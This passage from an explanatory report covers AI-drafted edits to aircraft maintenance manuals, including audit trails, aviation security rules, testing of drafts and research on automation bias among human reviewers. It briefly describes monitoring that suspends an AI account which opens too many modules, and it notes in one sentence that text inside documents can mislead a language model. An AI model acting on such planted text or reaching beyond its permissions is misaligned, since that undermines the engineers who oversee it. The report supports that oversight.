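The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the reviewer clicked "approve" without opening the drawing, the log will still preserve that approval for decades. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, because the next entry links to the last one that exists.

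### What the EU requires of medicine manufacturers

Medicine factories depend on their records for a similar reason, since nobody can tell from a finished tablet whether the staff followed the procedure. Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the current EU guidance on computer systems in medicine manufacturing, manufacturers should use a risk assessment to decide whether to build in an automatic audit trail. They should document the reason for changing or deleting relevant data, and record who entered, changed, confirmed or deleted it and when. Only a Qualified Person, the expert legally responsible for releasing medicines, may certify a batch in the system. This is much like letting only an authorised engineer approve the AI's draft.

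A draft replacement from July 2025, *Annex 11*, is stricter. PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, wrote it with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The audit trail would record the user, time, reason, and old and new values. No user could edit the trail. Only an administrator with no part in production could change its settings, and any such change would create an entry. Someone not directly involved in the work would review the trail, normally before the batch is released. For paper signatures on electronic records, the draft suggests printing the record's hash on the signature page.

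But that trail covers "manual user interactions", so a model's draft might not appear in it until a person accepted the change. It also doesn't list the model's version, the instructions or the source passages, so aviation companies that copied it would have to add those fields. A draft standard on AI logging from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, may help because it covers user requests and their outcomes, signs that a model's performance is drifting, and human interventions.

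The companion draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI itself and would keep language models out of critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, because they may not always give the same output for the same input. In other applications, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure that the output was suitable. It is debatable whether drafting the torque edit would count as critical under such a rule, because a wrong torque is dangerous but the draft has no effect until an engineer approves it.

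Neither draft is final. The consultation closed in October 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025), and respondents showed some support for allowing generative AI. In *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of a summer 2026 workshop, EMA asked experts which safeguards might make that possible and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits regardless. Minutes from EMA (2026) give early 2027 as the planned publication date for Annex 22. Until then, the 2011 text is the better guide to what the EU requires, and the drafts are mainly useful for ideas.

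### Information security

Limiting the AI's account provides little protection if an intruder can log in as the engineer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) requires airlines, maintenance organisations and the organisations that manage airworthiness to control security risks that could affect aviation safety, with exceptions for some that work only on light aircraft. It has applied since 22 February 2026. A companion regulation for manufacturers has applied since October 2025, according to Papageorgiou's *Part-IS is now fully applicable* (2026), a post on EASA's website.

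The airline has to identify the systems and data at risk and its connections with other organisations, then rate each risk by how likely it is and how severe the consequences would be. An AI on a supplier's servers adds a connection, so the airline must update its assessment when it starts using the AI. It must also require contractors that could expose it to such risks to report security events.

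The European Commission also requires measures that detect when a system departs from its normal behaviour and give a warning. For example, an AI working on one torque value should normally open one or two modules. If its account opens 300, monitoring software could suspend the account and alert someone. Recovery is fairly simple when the AI can write only to working copies, because the publisher can throw those away. The organisation must set in advance how quickly it will return to a safe state.

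If an incident or weakness could pose a significant risk to aviation safety, the organisation must notify its authority as soon as it knows, then send a report within 72 hours unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. If the problem affects an aircraft or component, the organisation must also send the same reports to the design approval holder. These requirements would almost certainly cover an intruder's change to a torque value on a live task card, but probably not an ordinary drafting error that the reviewer catches.

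Text inside a document can mislead a language model, which is another reason to enforce its permissions in separate software.

### Withdrawing a bad edit

Suppose the AI misread the changeover as serial number 90, as in the earlier example, and the reviewer missed the error, so it ended up in issue 7. The older bolts on aircraft 90 to 100 would then get too much torque.

The manufacturer should tell operators at once to stop using issue 7 for the eleven affected aircraft, then publish a corrected issue 8. Going back to issue 6 would be a mistake, because it gives 40 newton metres for every aircraft, including those with the newer bolt. Regulators may make the manufacturer's instruction binding. For example, the FAA prohibited operators from using a manual task for Airbus A330s and A340s that gave the wrong torque for the nuts that hold a pitot probe, which helps to measure airspeed. It also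 ordered them to tighten the nuts again.

The next job is to find every copy of the error. The audit trail identifies the bad edit but doesn't show who has used it, so the manufacturer also needs its distribution list and the links from the module to other documents. Operators have to look for printed task cards and answers from AI search tools that contain the error. The wrong value may well be in several manuals. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A318, A319, A320 and A321 Airplanes* (2007) describes updates that inadvertently introduced wrong torques for the forward engine mount bolts into the aircraft manual, the engine manual and a manual for changing engines quickly.

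Each operator then searches its maintenance records for work done on the bolt on aircraft 90 to 100 since issue 7 came out. The FAA (2024) ordered a similar search after certain revisions of the manual for the Diamond DA 62, a small twin-engine aeroplane, gave wrong torques for the bolts that attach the horizontal stabiliser. Owners had to review their records to find out which torque had been used, and tighten the bolts correctly if necessary. A US record doesn't have to include the torque, so the cited revision may be the only clue. If an entry refers only to "the maintenance manual", the operator can compare its date with the publication dates, but someone may have been working from an old printout, so it is safer to check the bolt.

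Engineers have to decide what the check involves. A loose bolt may need only tightening, unless the parts have moved and worn each other, but an overtightened bolt may have stretched, and slackening it to 40 newton metres won't repair it. In another case, the manual for some Airbus A319s and A320s gave the wrong unit of torque for the forward engine mount. The US Department of Transportation published an order requiring operators to identify the affected engines and check the torque of their bolts. If a bolt turned during the check, the operator had to tighten it, eventually replace the mount's bolts, nuts and washers, and inspect the bolt holes for cracks and deformation.

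Finally, the manufacturer should use the audit trail to look for other edits that may contain errors with the same cause. If the AI misread 101 because the scan of the drawing was faint, it may have misread other numbers on that scan, and the edits that used those numbers need checking even if nobody has reported a problem.

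## Testing a proposed edit before approval

Catching a wrong changeover in a draft takes much less work than searching the maintenance records of every affected aircraft later. The tests below run from quickest to slowest, so that an engineer doesn't spend an hour on a draft that software could have rejected in a second.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Unrequested changes, values that differ from the source, lost warnings, wrong aircraft, broken markup | A value from the wrong part of the source, a step nobody wrote |
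| Language check | Long sentences and words with more than one meaning | A clear sentence with the wrong torque |
| Second model | Some contradictions and missing conditions | Many errors, while raising false alarms |
| Engineer | Text that doesn't match the design | Obstacles that the drawing doesn't show |
| Trial on the aircraft | Steps nobody can do, missing tools | A wrong value that the tool can still apply |

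### Fixed rules

Ordinary software applies fixed rules the same way every time. It should validate the file first, because it can't reliably find a torque value in a module with broken markup. An S1000D module has to follow the project's business rules and match a schema, which sets out the elements it may contain and where they go. According to PTC's *Release a Data Module for Verification*, a help page for publishing software, a module with validation errors can't move to the next step until someone corrects them.

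This first check may reject many edits, since a model can get the torque value right and still return a file that the publisher can't use. *FLY-EVAL++* (2026), a method for testing language models that predict flight data, checks the format of each answer before its content. The format check eliminated 67 percent of the 66 models in the test.

Next, the software compares the draft with issue 6, including the hidden markup. The torque edit passes if the narrowed serial number range and the new 45 newton metre step are the only differences.

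The software then finds each changed number, converts it to a common unit and compares it with the drawing. A range check, which tests only whether a value is plausible, would catch 450 newton metres but not 54. The comparison needs a small tolerance for rounding, since 33 pound-feet is 44.7 newton metres, but a tolerance of 15 percent would let the old value of 40 pass as 45.

The software should check that each warning has the same wording, and comes before the same step, in the edited text as in the original. This catches warnings that the AI weakened or moved, as well as any it deleted.

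Effectivity is best tested on the finished pages. The software generates the bolt installation page for every aircraft from 1 to 999, once from issue 6 and once from the draft. The two versions should be identical for aircraft 1 to 100 and differ only in the torque for aircraft 101 to 999. If the AI entered 90 as the changeover, the pages for aircraft 90 to 100 would also change, and the draft would fail. The engineer has to enter the expected range when opening the job, because a range supplied by the AI could contain the same mistake as the draft, and the test would miss it.

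The torque edit passes all these rules, but they can't confirm that 45 is for the right bolt.

### Simplified Technical English

ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English (STE) is an international standard for writing technical documents in restricted English. ASD's *Frequently Asked Questions* traces it to 1979, when European airlines asked manufacturers for a shared way of writing manuals. Some manufacturers wrote in American English, some in British English and some in English as a second language, and many airlines had to translate parts of the manuals for their technicians.

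STE consists of writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, most of which have one meaning and one part of speech. For example, "fall" means to move down under gravity, so writers can't use it for a drop in pressure. They must also use "start" instead of "begin" or "commence". Companies may add their own technical terms. Procedures use direct commands, and any condition the reader must know before doing a step comes first in the sentence. The current version, Issue 9, dates from January 2025.

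EASA's *Annex II to ED Decision 2022/011/R* (2022), guidance for maintenance organisations, recommends "simplified English" for English-language procedures. It also recommends stating in procedures where the order of steps is critical and where technicians may change it. A language checker can find unapproved words, but it can't determine whether the order of steps matters.

The new tightening step is a short command and should pass with little trouble. A strict checker might flag "metres", because STE uses American spelling. It would not flag "Tighten the bolt to 54 newton meters", which is equally good STE.

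Correcting the language can also introduce errors. In STE, "about" means "concerned with", so "leave a gap of about 2 millimetres" needs "approximately" instead. An AI that deletes "about" turns a rough figure into an exact one. ASD maintains that STE, if correctly used, doesn't change a text's meaning, because the standard requires a writer with technical and linguistic expertise. That argument doesn't apply to a language model working alone, so the fixed-rule checks should run again after any language correction.

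Older text generators could guarantee the correct style. *Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation* describes building the standard into a program's grammar and vocabulary, so it could produce "Do a test on the power supply" but never "Test the power supply". A language model has no such restriction by default. Companies sell STE checkers, some based on AI, but ASD doesn't endorse or certify any of them.

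### Checking the meaning

An engineer then checks the draft against the design. For the torque edit, the engineer confirms that note 4 on the drawing applies to this bolt and that the 45 newton metre value is for dry threads, and looks for any other tasks that depend on the old value.

The railway industry divides the work similarly. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes using software to find formal errors in data for a European train control system, and a reviewer to find what doesn't match the intention. At the company CLEARSY, an engineer other than its designer must also review each checking rule. Publishers should do the same, because one badly written rule could let the same error through in every module.

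A second language model could check the draft before the engineer reads it. It should get the drawing and the text, but not the first model's explanation, which might lead it to the same mistake. Whether this is worth doing depends on how many errors the second model finds and how many false alarms the engineer has to investigate.

### How well AI finds errors

Recall is the share of real errors that an error checker finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured both with FinED-Bench, a set of 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, containing 4,123 errors. GPT-4o planted errors based on examples from financial experts, and five experts checked the results. A model had to find the passage containing an error and name the right type of error.

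GPT-4o was the best of the models tested on the main set, with a precision of 37.8 percent and a recall of 67.1 percent. For every 100 errors in the documents, it found 67 and raised about 110 false alarms, some of which pointed to a real error but misidentified its type.

| Type of error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 73.9% | 90.0% |
| Different numbers for the same thing | 9.5% | 60.0% |
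| Wrong calculation | 6.3% | 22.2% |
| Ambiguous wording | 0% | 0% |
| All 15 types | 37.8% | 67.1% |

The second row is the closest to a case where one module gives a torque of 40 and another gives 45. More than nine in ten of GPT-4o's alarms about such conflicts were false, so numbers should be compared using fixed rules.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the results came out. On a small English set with 198 errors, the newer GPT-5 found half of the errors, and 57.3 percent of the errors it flagged were real. Two second-year finance students checked 100 of the main documents. They found fewer errors than GPT-4o in each of the three broad categories, but more than 80 percent of the errors they flagged were real.

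Wang, Yang and colleagues used text that is more like a maintenance manual in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026). They planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese technical standards. The errors included inconsistent terms, wrong references, and confusion between "shall", "should" and "may". Human reviewers found 83 percent of the errors, and the best model working alone, GPT-5.6-sol, found 52 percent.

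The models did better with a system that combined general reviewers, specialists in each type of error and fixed-rule scanners. It raised GPT-5.5's recall from 51 to 73 percent. But more searching can also mean more false alarms. When He and colleagues asked five smaller models about one type of error at a time instead of all types at once, average recall rose from 28 to 37 percent but precision fell from 37 to 16 percent.

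Using several models helps less than it might seem. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in research papers and ran the same reviewing system with six different models. The best model found 71.6 percent of the errors and the weakest 33 percent. If the models had missed errors independently, fewer than 1 percent of the errors would have escaped all six, but 16.7 percent did, which suggests that some errors are hard for every model. People who used the system on real papers complained mostly about false alarms and trivial comments.

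There seems to be no comparable test on aircraft maintenance manuals, and the newest models may do better than these. But in real use, a larger share of alarms will probably be false, because these researchers planted several errors in each document and most real edits should have none. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts contain an error. A checker that finds 67 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good drafts would raise about 7 correct alarms and 50 false ones.

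A second model is therefore useful as an extra check. If it finds no problems, the engineer should still read the draft as carefully as they would have without it.

### Performing the procedure on an aircraft

EASA advises maintenance organisations to verify and validate their own procedures, and any changes to them, before use where practicable. It also wants people who know the task well to help design the procedures. The same reasoning applies to manufacturers' manuals, but manufacturers tried out few of their procedures when Chaparro and Groff visited them around 2001.

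A technician who didn't help write the edit should do the job using only the edited text and the tools it lists. An observer watches without helping and notes each time the technician stops, guesses or reaches for another tool. Afterwards, an inspector checks the aircraft as they would after a routine job.

Nobody can test every edit this way, because each test takes an aircraft out of use. Chaparro and Groff proposed prioritizing procedures by their potential effect on safety or cost, using a system like MSG-3, the industry's method for deciding which scheduled maintenance an aircraft needs. For AI edits, a reasonable starting rule would be to test any that add, remove or reorder a physical step or change a tool, and to skip spelling corrections.

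The torque edit doesn't change the steps or the tool, but the bolt is new, so it makes sense to run a short trial on an aircraft with serial number 101 or later. The trial would show whether the wrench fits the new bolt and can be set to 45, though it couldn't confirm that 45 is the right torque.

Some edits would be stopped only by this test. Suppose technicians have asked which side of the joint to work from, and the AI adds a sentence before the tightening step: "Put the torque wrench on the bolt head from the inboard side." The drawing shows the bolt head on that side. The file is valid, the values match, the language is simple, and the second model's check and the engineer's review turn up no errors. But on aircraft 120, a hydraulic hose shown on a different drawing runs across the bolt head, and the wrench won't go on. A three-dimensional computer model of the whole aircraft might have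 revealed the problem, but only if it showed the hose in its actual position and accounted for the space a hand needs.

An engineer might solve this with an adapter that reaches past the hose. An adapter in line with the handle makes the lever longer, so the bolt gets more torque than the wrench shows. If the wrench is 400 millimetres long and the adapter adds 50, the correct setting is:

45 × 400 / (400 + 50) = 40 newton metres

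The correct wrench setting is now the same as the old torque. A rule that compares every torque with the drawing would reject this setting, and a hurried reviewer might change it to 45 newton metres, which would put about 51 on the bolt. The module should therefore list the required torque, the adapter and the wrench setting separately, and the edit should go back to the first test with the engineer's calculation added as a source.

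### Trial edits with known answers

A publisher needs trial edits with known answers to measure how often the AI gets edits wrong, because testing each proposed edit doesn't show this. Past revisions are a good source. The AI gets the old module, the drawing and the engineer's request, and software compares the AI's draft with the module that the engineers approved.

Some trials should use a task that the AI ought to question or refuse. For example, a change request might list 45 as a misprint for 40 when 45 is correct, or the drawing might be out of date.

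The known answers need checking too. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) examined tests of AI-written code for computer chips and found that roughly 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were ambiguous. Many tasks that every model failed turned out to be faulty. A model may also remember an answer from a published manual it saw in training. A study by He and colleagues avoided this by using documents published after their models' training data ended. A manual publisher could use unpublished revisions, or change the values and serial numbers in old ones.

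The publisher should score each draft before applying the fixed rules, to measure the AI's performance, and again afterward, to measure the quality of what would reach the engineer. The publisher should also plant errors in good drafts to see whether the rules catch them.

Testers should group trials by risk, with spelling corrections in one group, reworded steps in another, and changes to values, warnings or effectivity in a third. The third group is the riskiest but often the easiest to score, because software can check whether a torque value is correct. A person usually has to judge whether a reworded step still means the same thing.

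### How many trials are enough

Suppose the AI gets a share p of edits wrong, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets n trials in a row right is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the publisher needs so many trials that an AI with that error rate would have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

0.999<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

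n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That makes about 3,000 trials without a single failure. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

| Trials with no failures | Error rate, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Below about 3 in 100 |
| 300 | Below about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Below about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below about 1 in 10,000 |

Supporting the same claim takes about 4,740 trials with one failure and about 6,300 with two. The publisher has to set the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

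Independence is harder to achieve than the number. Running 100 edits 30 times each gives 3,000 results, but they mostly show how the AI handles those 100 edits. Edits based on the same drawing are also alike, because a faint scan could spoil all of them. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a set is worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of trials per drawing, and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 300 drawings, 10 trials for each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. If none fails, the publisher can claim an error rate below about 1 in 180.

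### Why easy edits can't vouch for hard ones

If the AI passes all 3,000 trials, of which 2,900 are spelling corrections and 100 are changes to effectivity, the result supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000 only for work with the same mix. The 100 effectivity trials alone can't rule out an error rate of nearly 3 percent on such changes.

An AI that got 1 in 50 effectivity edits wrong would still have a 13 percent chance of making no errors in a test of 100. If the publisher then used it for 1,000 such edits, it should expect about 20 errors. Another thousand spelling trials wouldn't change that estimate, because copying a word correctly doesn't require working out which aircraft a step applies to. The DELEGATE-52 results also suggest that success at one kind of edit may not carry over to another, since most models did well only in Python programming.

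To claim 1 in 1,000 for any group, the publisher therefore needs 3,000 trials from that group. The trials should also be as hard as the real work. Trials on a module with one torque value and one range are a poor test for a module with six overlapping ranges and conditions that depend on service bulletins.

Many publishers won't have 3,000 past effectivity edits. Software can generate more, but invented edits may be easier than real ones, and edits made from the same template will tend to fail together. A publisher with 300 good trials should claim a failure rate no lower than 1 in 100 and plan its other checks for that rate.

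### Repeating the tests after a change

These calculations assume that the error rate stays the same. A new model may have a different error rate, so the old model's 3,000 successes don't count as evidence for the new one. The same applies after changes to the instructions, the search tool or the software that applies the edits. Some of these changes may also require a notice to the FAA.

Changing only the instructions can greatly affect how many errors a model detects. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed research manuscripts containing 145 known errors. They detected 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when told to verify the content.

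A publisher considering a new model can first run it and the current model on the same trials and look at every edit where their drafts differ. This quickly shows new kinds of mistakes. If the new model looks better, the publisher still needs to run the full set of trials before anyone relies on a claimed error rate.

Some of those trials should be new. If developers correct the system after each failure and rerun the same 3,000 edits, it will eventually pass them all, perhaps only because they have adjusted it to those edits.

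To catch unannounced changes to the supplier's model, the publisher could run 50 high-risk trials every morning, chosen at random from a large set. If the error rate had jumped to 5 percent, there would be a 92 percent chance that the day's trials would include at least one failure. If it had risen only to 1 in 1,000, the chance would be about 5 percent, so the daily trials can't replace running the full set.

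## How reliably people catch errors before signing

After the automatic tests pass, an engineer must still read and approve the torque edit. The signature establishes who is responsible, but it makes the edit safer only if the engineer would have noticed an error. There seem to be no published experiments on people approving AI edits to aircraft manuals. The closest studies come from medicine, where doctors already check text that AI drafts.

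### Doctors checking AI drafts

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies on average, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Ninety percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

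Training in AI does not seem to stop people from missing its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases, so it was probably nearer 28 points on the three with errors.

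Experience helps more, but even very experienced reviewers miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms beside suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

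People may also be confident in a poor check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks, and they were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. An engineer could similarly confirm that the bolt module opens, has the right issue number and gives a plausible torque, without finding out whether the note on the drawing is about this bolt.

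Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on AI and four in which they did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, overreliance was much weaker or absent. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

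Human review is worth having, but its reliability varies too much for a publisher to assume a detection rate, so each publisher has to measure how many errors its own engineers miss.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, long before language models existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it partly to people's preference for mental shortcuts and partly to their belief that the system's judgement is better than their own.

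Over-reliance on the AI leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An engineer commits the first by following bad advice, such as approving 54 newton metres because the AI wrote it, and the second by missing a problem, such as not asking whether the threads should be dry because the AI didn't mention it.

Missing information is especially hard to spot. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, points out that nothing in a draft shows what is missing from it, so the reviewer would have to redo the work to find out. Edits to manuals are a little easier to check, because a comparison with the previous issue will show a deleted warning, though not a cleaning step that is missing from both issues.

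### When errors become rare

When an AI makes fewer errors, its reviewers may become worse at finding them. This is called the prevalence effect, and it also affects radiologists and airport baggage screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10 percent of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells, although they knew the proportion in advance. Cell images are harder to judge than torque values, so this figure does not predict how many errors reviewers would miss in manuals.

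Reviewers who get used to clean drafts may miss more of the remaining errors, which could cancel out much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 1,000 edits wrong and reviewers miss 10 percent of the errors, so two reach the manual. If a newer model gets only four wrong but reviewers now miss half of them, two still reach the manual.

Skipping checks can even look like good management. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) set up a task in which checking a whole document took 27 minutes and missing an error carried a 600-minute penalty. A full check was therefore worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of documents contained an error. The reviewer, an AI model, usually checked either everything or nothing, switching near that error rate. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but a manager could easily make the same calculation.

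If publishing one wrong torque value leads to 2,000 hours of record searches and repeat work on aircraft, a 20-minute check that catches the error is worthwhile even when only one edit in 6,000 is wrong. The risk of an accident is a further reason to check.

Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently correct assistant 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant still persuaded them 48 percent of the time.

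An engineer who approves manual edits gets very little feedback. A wrong torque value may not cause trouble for years, and about half of the technicians in Chaparro and colleagues' survey seldom reported the errors they found.

### The second look that aviation already requires

In aviation, more than one person checks the most dangerous physical work. Under section 121.369 of the eCFR, a US airline's manual must designate required inspection items, which include at least any maintenance or alteration that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts.

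Section 121.371 prohibits anyone from inspecting their own work on these items. The inspector must be trained, certificated and authorised to do the inspection, and must work under the control of an inspection unit. The airline keeps a list of its inspectors by name. Only the unit's supervisors, or the manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance, may overrule an inspector, so a maintenance shift supervisor under time pressure cannot.

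European rules are more flexible about the method. Point 145.A.48, as reproduced in Sofema Aviation Services' *EASA Part 145 Performance of Maintenance EASA.145.A.48 R0* (2020), requires maintenance organisations to use an error-capturing method after any critical maintenance task. UK CAA's *AMC3 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance*, the British version of the guidance, lists visual inspections, functional tests and rigging checks as examples, and says that some jobs may need several. An independent inspection is another option. If unforeseen circumstances leave only one qualified person available, that person may reinspect their own work.

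The landing gear bolt could well be covered, because Bentley (2025), writing for a training company, lists work on the landing gear's retraction system as an example of a critical task.

Probably neither set of rules covers editing the bolt's instructions. The American rules apply to "items of maintenance and alteration", and a change to a manual is neither. EASA has explained that its rule deals with errors made while performing maintenance, according to Aerossurance's *Critical Maintenance Tasks*.

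Inspecting the finished work would not catch the error either, because the inspector would compare the bolt with the same wrong page. Point 145.A.48 also requires procedures to reduce the risk of repeating an error in identical tasks. An organisation might have different technicians work on the left and right landing gear, but if both use the same page, both bolts will be wrong.

A publisher can still adopt these rules. It could have a named engineer review every change to a value, warning or effectivity. The engineer would be someone who neither requested nor drafted the edit, and the project manager could not overrule a rejection.

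### What a second reviewer adds

The number of errors that get past two reviewers is:

errors left = wrong edits × share the first reviewer misses × share of those the second also misses

Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits are wrong and the first reviewer misses 10 percent of them.

| Second reviewer | Calculation | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 0.1 | 2 |
| Independent, and also misses 10 percent | 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
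| Misses half of what the first missed | 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 1 |

An average of 0.2 errors per 1,000 edits is one in every 5,000. The real rate is probably higher, because two people who look at the same faint scan or read the same persuasive explanation tend to miss the same errors. Each may also take less care because the other is checking.

The first reviewer's miss rate matters just as much. If each reviewer missed two-thirds of the errors, as the doctors did with the patient messages, about nine of the 20 would get through even if the reviewers' mistakes were independent.

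Epping and colleagues found that when most individuals missed the rare cells, a majority vote of seven people missed more of them than one person did. A publisher should therefore let either reviewer stop an edit instead of deciding by majority vote.

Reviewers who work differently are less likely to miss the same errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. He did not count false alarms, which probably also increased when he pooled the results.

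For the torque edit, one reviewer could be an engineer who works from the drawing and the other a technician who has done the job. The technician is less likely to know whether 45 is the correct torque, but more likely to ask whether the threads should be dry.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Showing the change beside its source** has the most direct support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 percent of these facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had a second AI's explanation.

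| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 41% |

(The last column follows from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.)

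With the explanations, people worked faster and were just as confident, but they caught far fewer errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. The three paragraphs worked well for simple facts such as a location, but people seemed to do better with the full article for lists and summaries.

An engineer should therefore be able to open the whole drawing as well as the relevant note, but should not see the AI's argument for the change. A reference alone isn't enough. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a study with 90 participants, people tended to rate statements as more accurate when they came with citations, even though the researchers had put errors in some of them. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that showing people how much of a text had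 verified support helped them tell true text from fabricated text. The display was idealised, though, and a real one would sometimes mark the wrong claims as verified.

**Finding the value before seeing the AI's** has good but less direct support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. People find a suggestion hard to ignore once they have seen it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who were given AI suggestions on 122 questions where confidence in the AI's answer was low adopted 61 percent of the wrong suggestions.

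For the torque edit, the engineer would open the drawing and type in the torque and the first serial number. Only then would the software show the AI's values and flag any difference. With nothing to copy, the engineer would find it almost impossible to approve the edit without looking at the drawing. This works for numbers, units and part numbers, but not for a reworded caution, which has no single right answer.

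**Planting known errors** makes errors less rare and lets checkers get feedback. Epping and colleagues tested something similar with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. A third of the images were tests, after which users saw the right answer. The rest were real, and one in five of those showed a cancerous cell. When half of the test images showed a cancerous cell, instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the real images but raised more false alarms.

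Copying that mix would add a lot of review work, because a publisher with 1,000 real edits would need another 500 test edits, 250 of them with errors. A much smaller number would still show how many errors each reviewer misses. If two reviewers see the same planted errors, the publisher can also measure how often they miss the same ones. The engineers should know about the tests in advance, and the system must block test edits from publication.

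Limiting how many edits an engineer checks each day is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to check a technical edit and can concentrate on this work for four hours a day, the limit is 12 edits. A thousand edits would then take one engineer about 84 working days, while an AI might draft them all in an afternoon. Without a limit, the engineer would feel pressure to hurry through the queue. A limit doesn't ensure careful reading, though, so it works best alongside planted errors that test whether engineers are reading carefully.

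### Whether technicians will lose the skill to question answers

All of these remedies need people who can recognise a wrong answer. Aviation Week reported that Ryan Kee, who runs technical operations at the US airline CommuteAir, worried at a 2026 industry conference that AI could stop technicians from developing that ability. Kee asked how people would know the information was wrong "if that's all you've ever been provided". He also argued that a company whose staff don't understand why a tool gives an answer will struggle to improve its own procedures.

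Alice Belcher of Delta disagreed that this was a big change. Delta TechOps had used machine learning for almost a decade, she said, and AI was just helping staff get to information they had been frustrated not to find. She expected people to lose their jobs to colleagues who were comfortable with AI rather than to AI itself.

Neither Kee nor Belcher offered measurements. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a subject well when they had learned the least, which supports Kee's concern. But Belcher is surely right that an hour hunting for a page teaches a technician little about landing gear.

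They may also have had different tools in mind. Some tools find the right page and leave the technician to read and interpret it, while others also do the interpreting and supply the torque or the diagnosis. Irons and colleagues found a similar difference in their experiment, where people caught more errors with retrieved paragraphs than with an AI's verdict.

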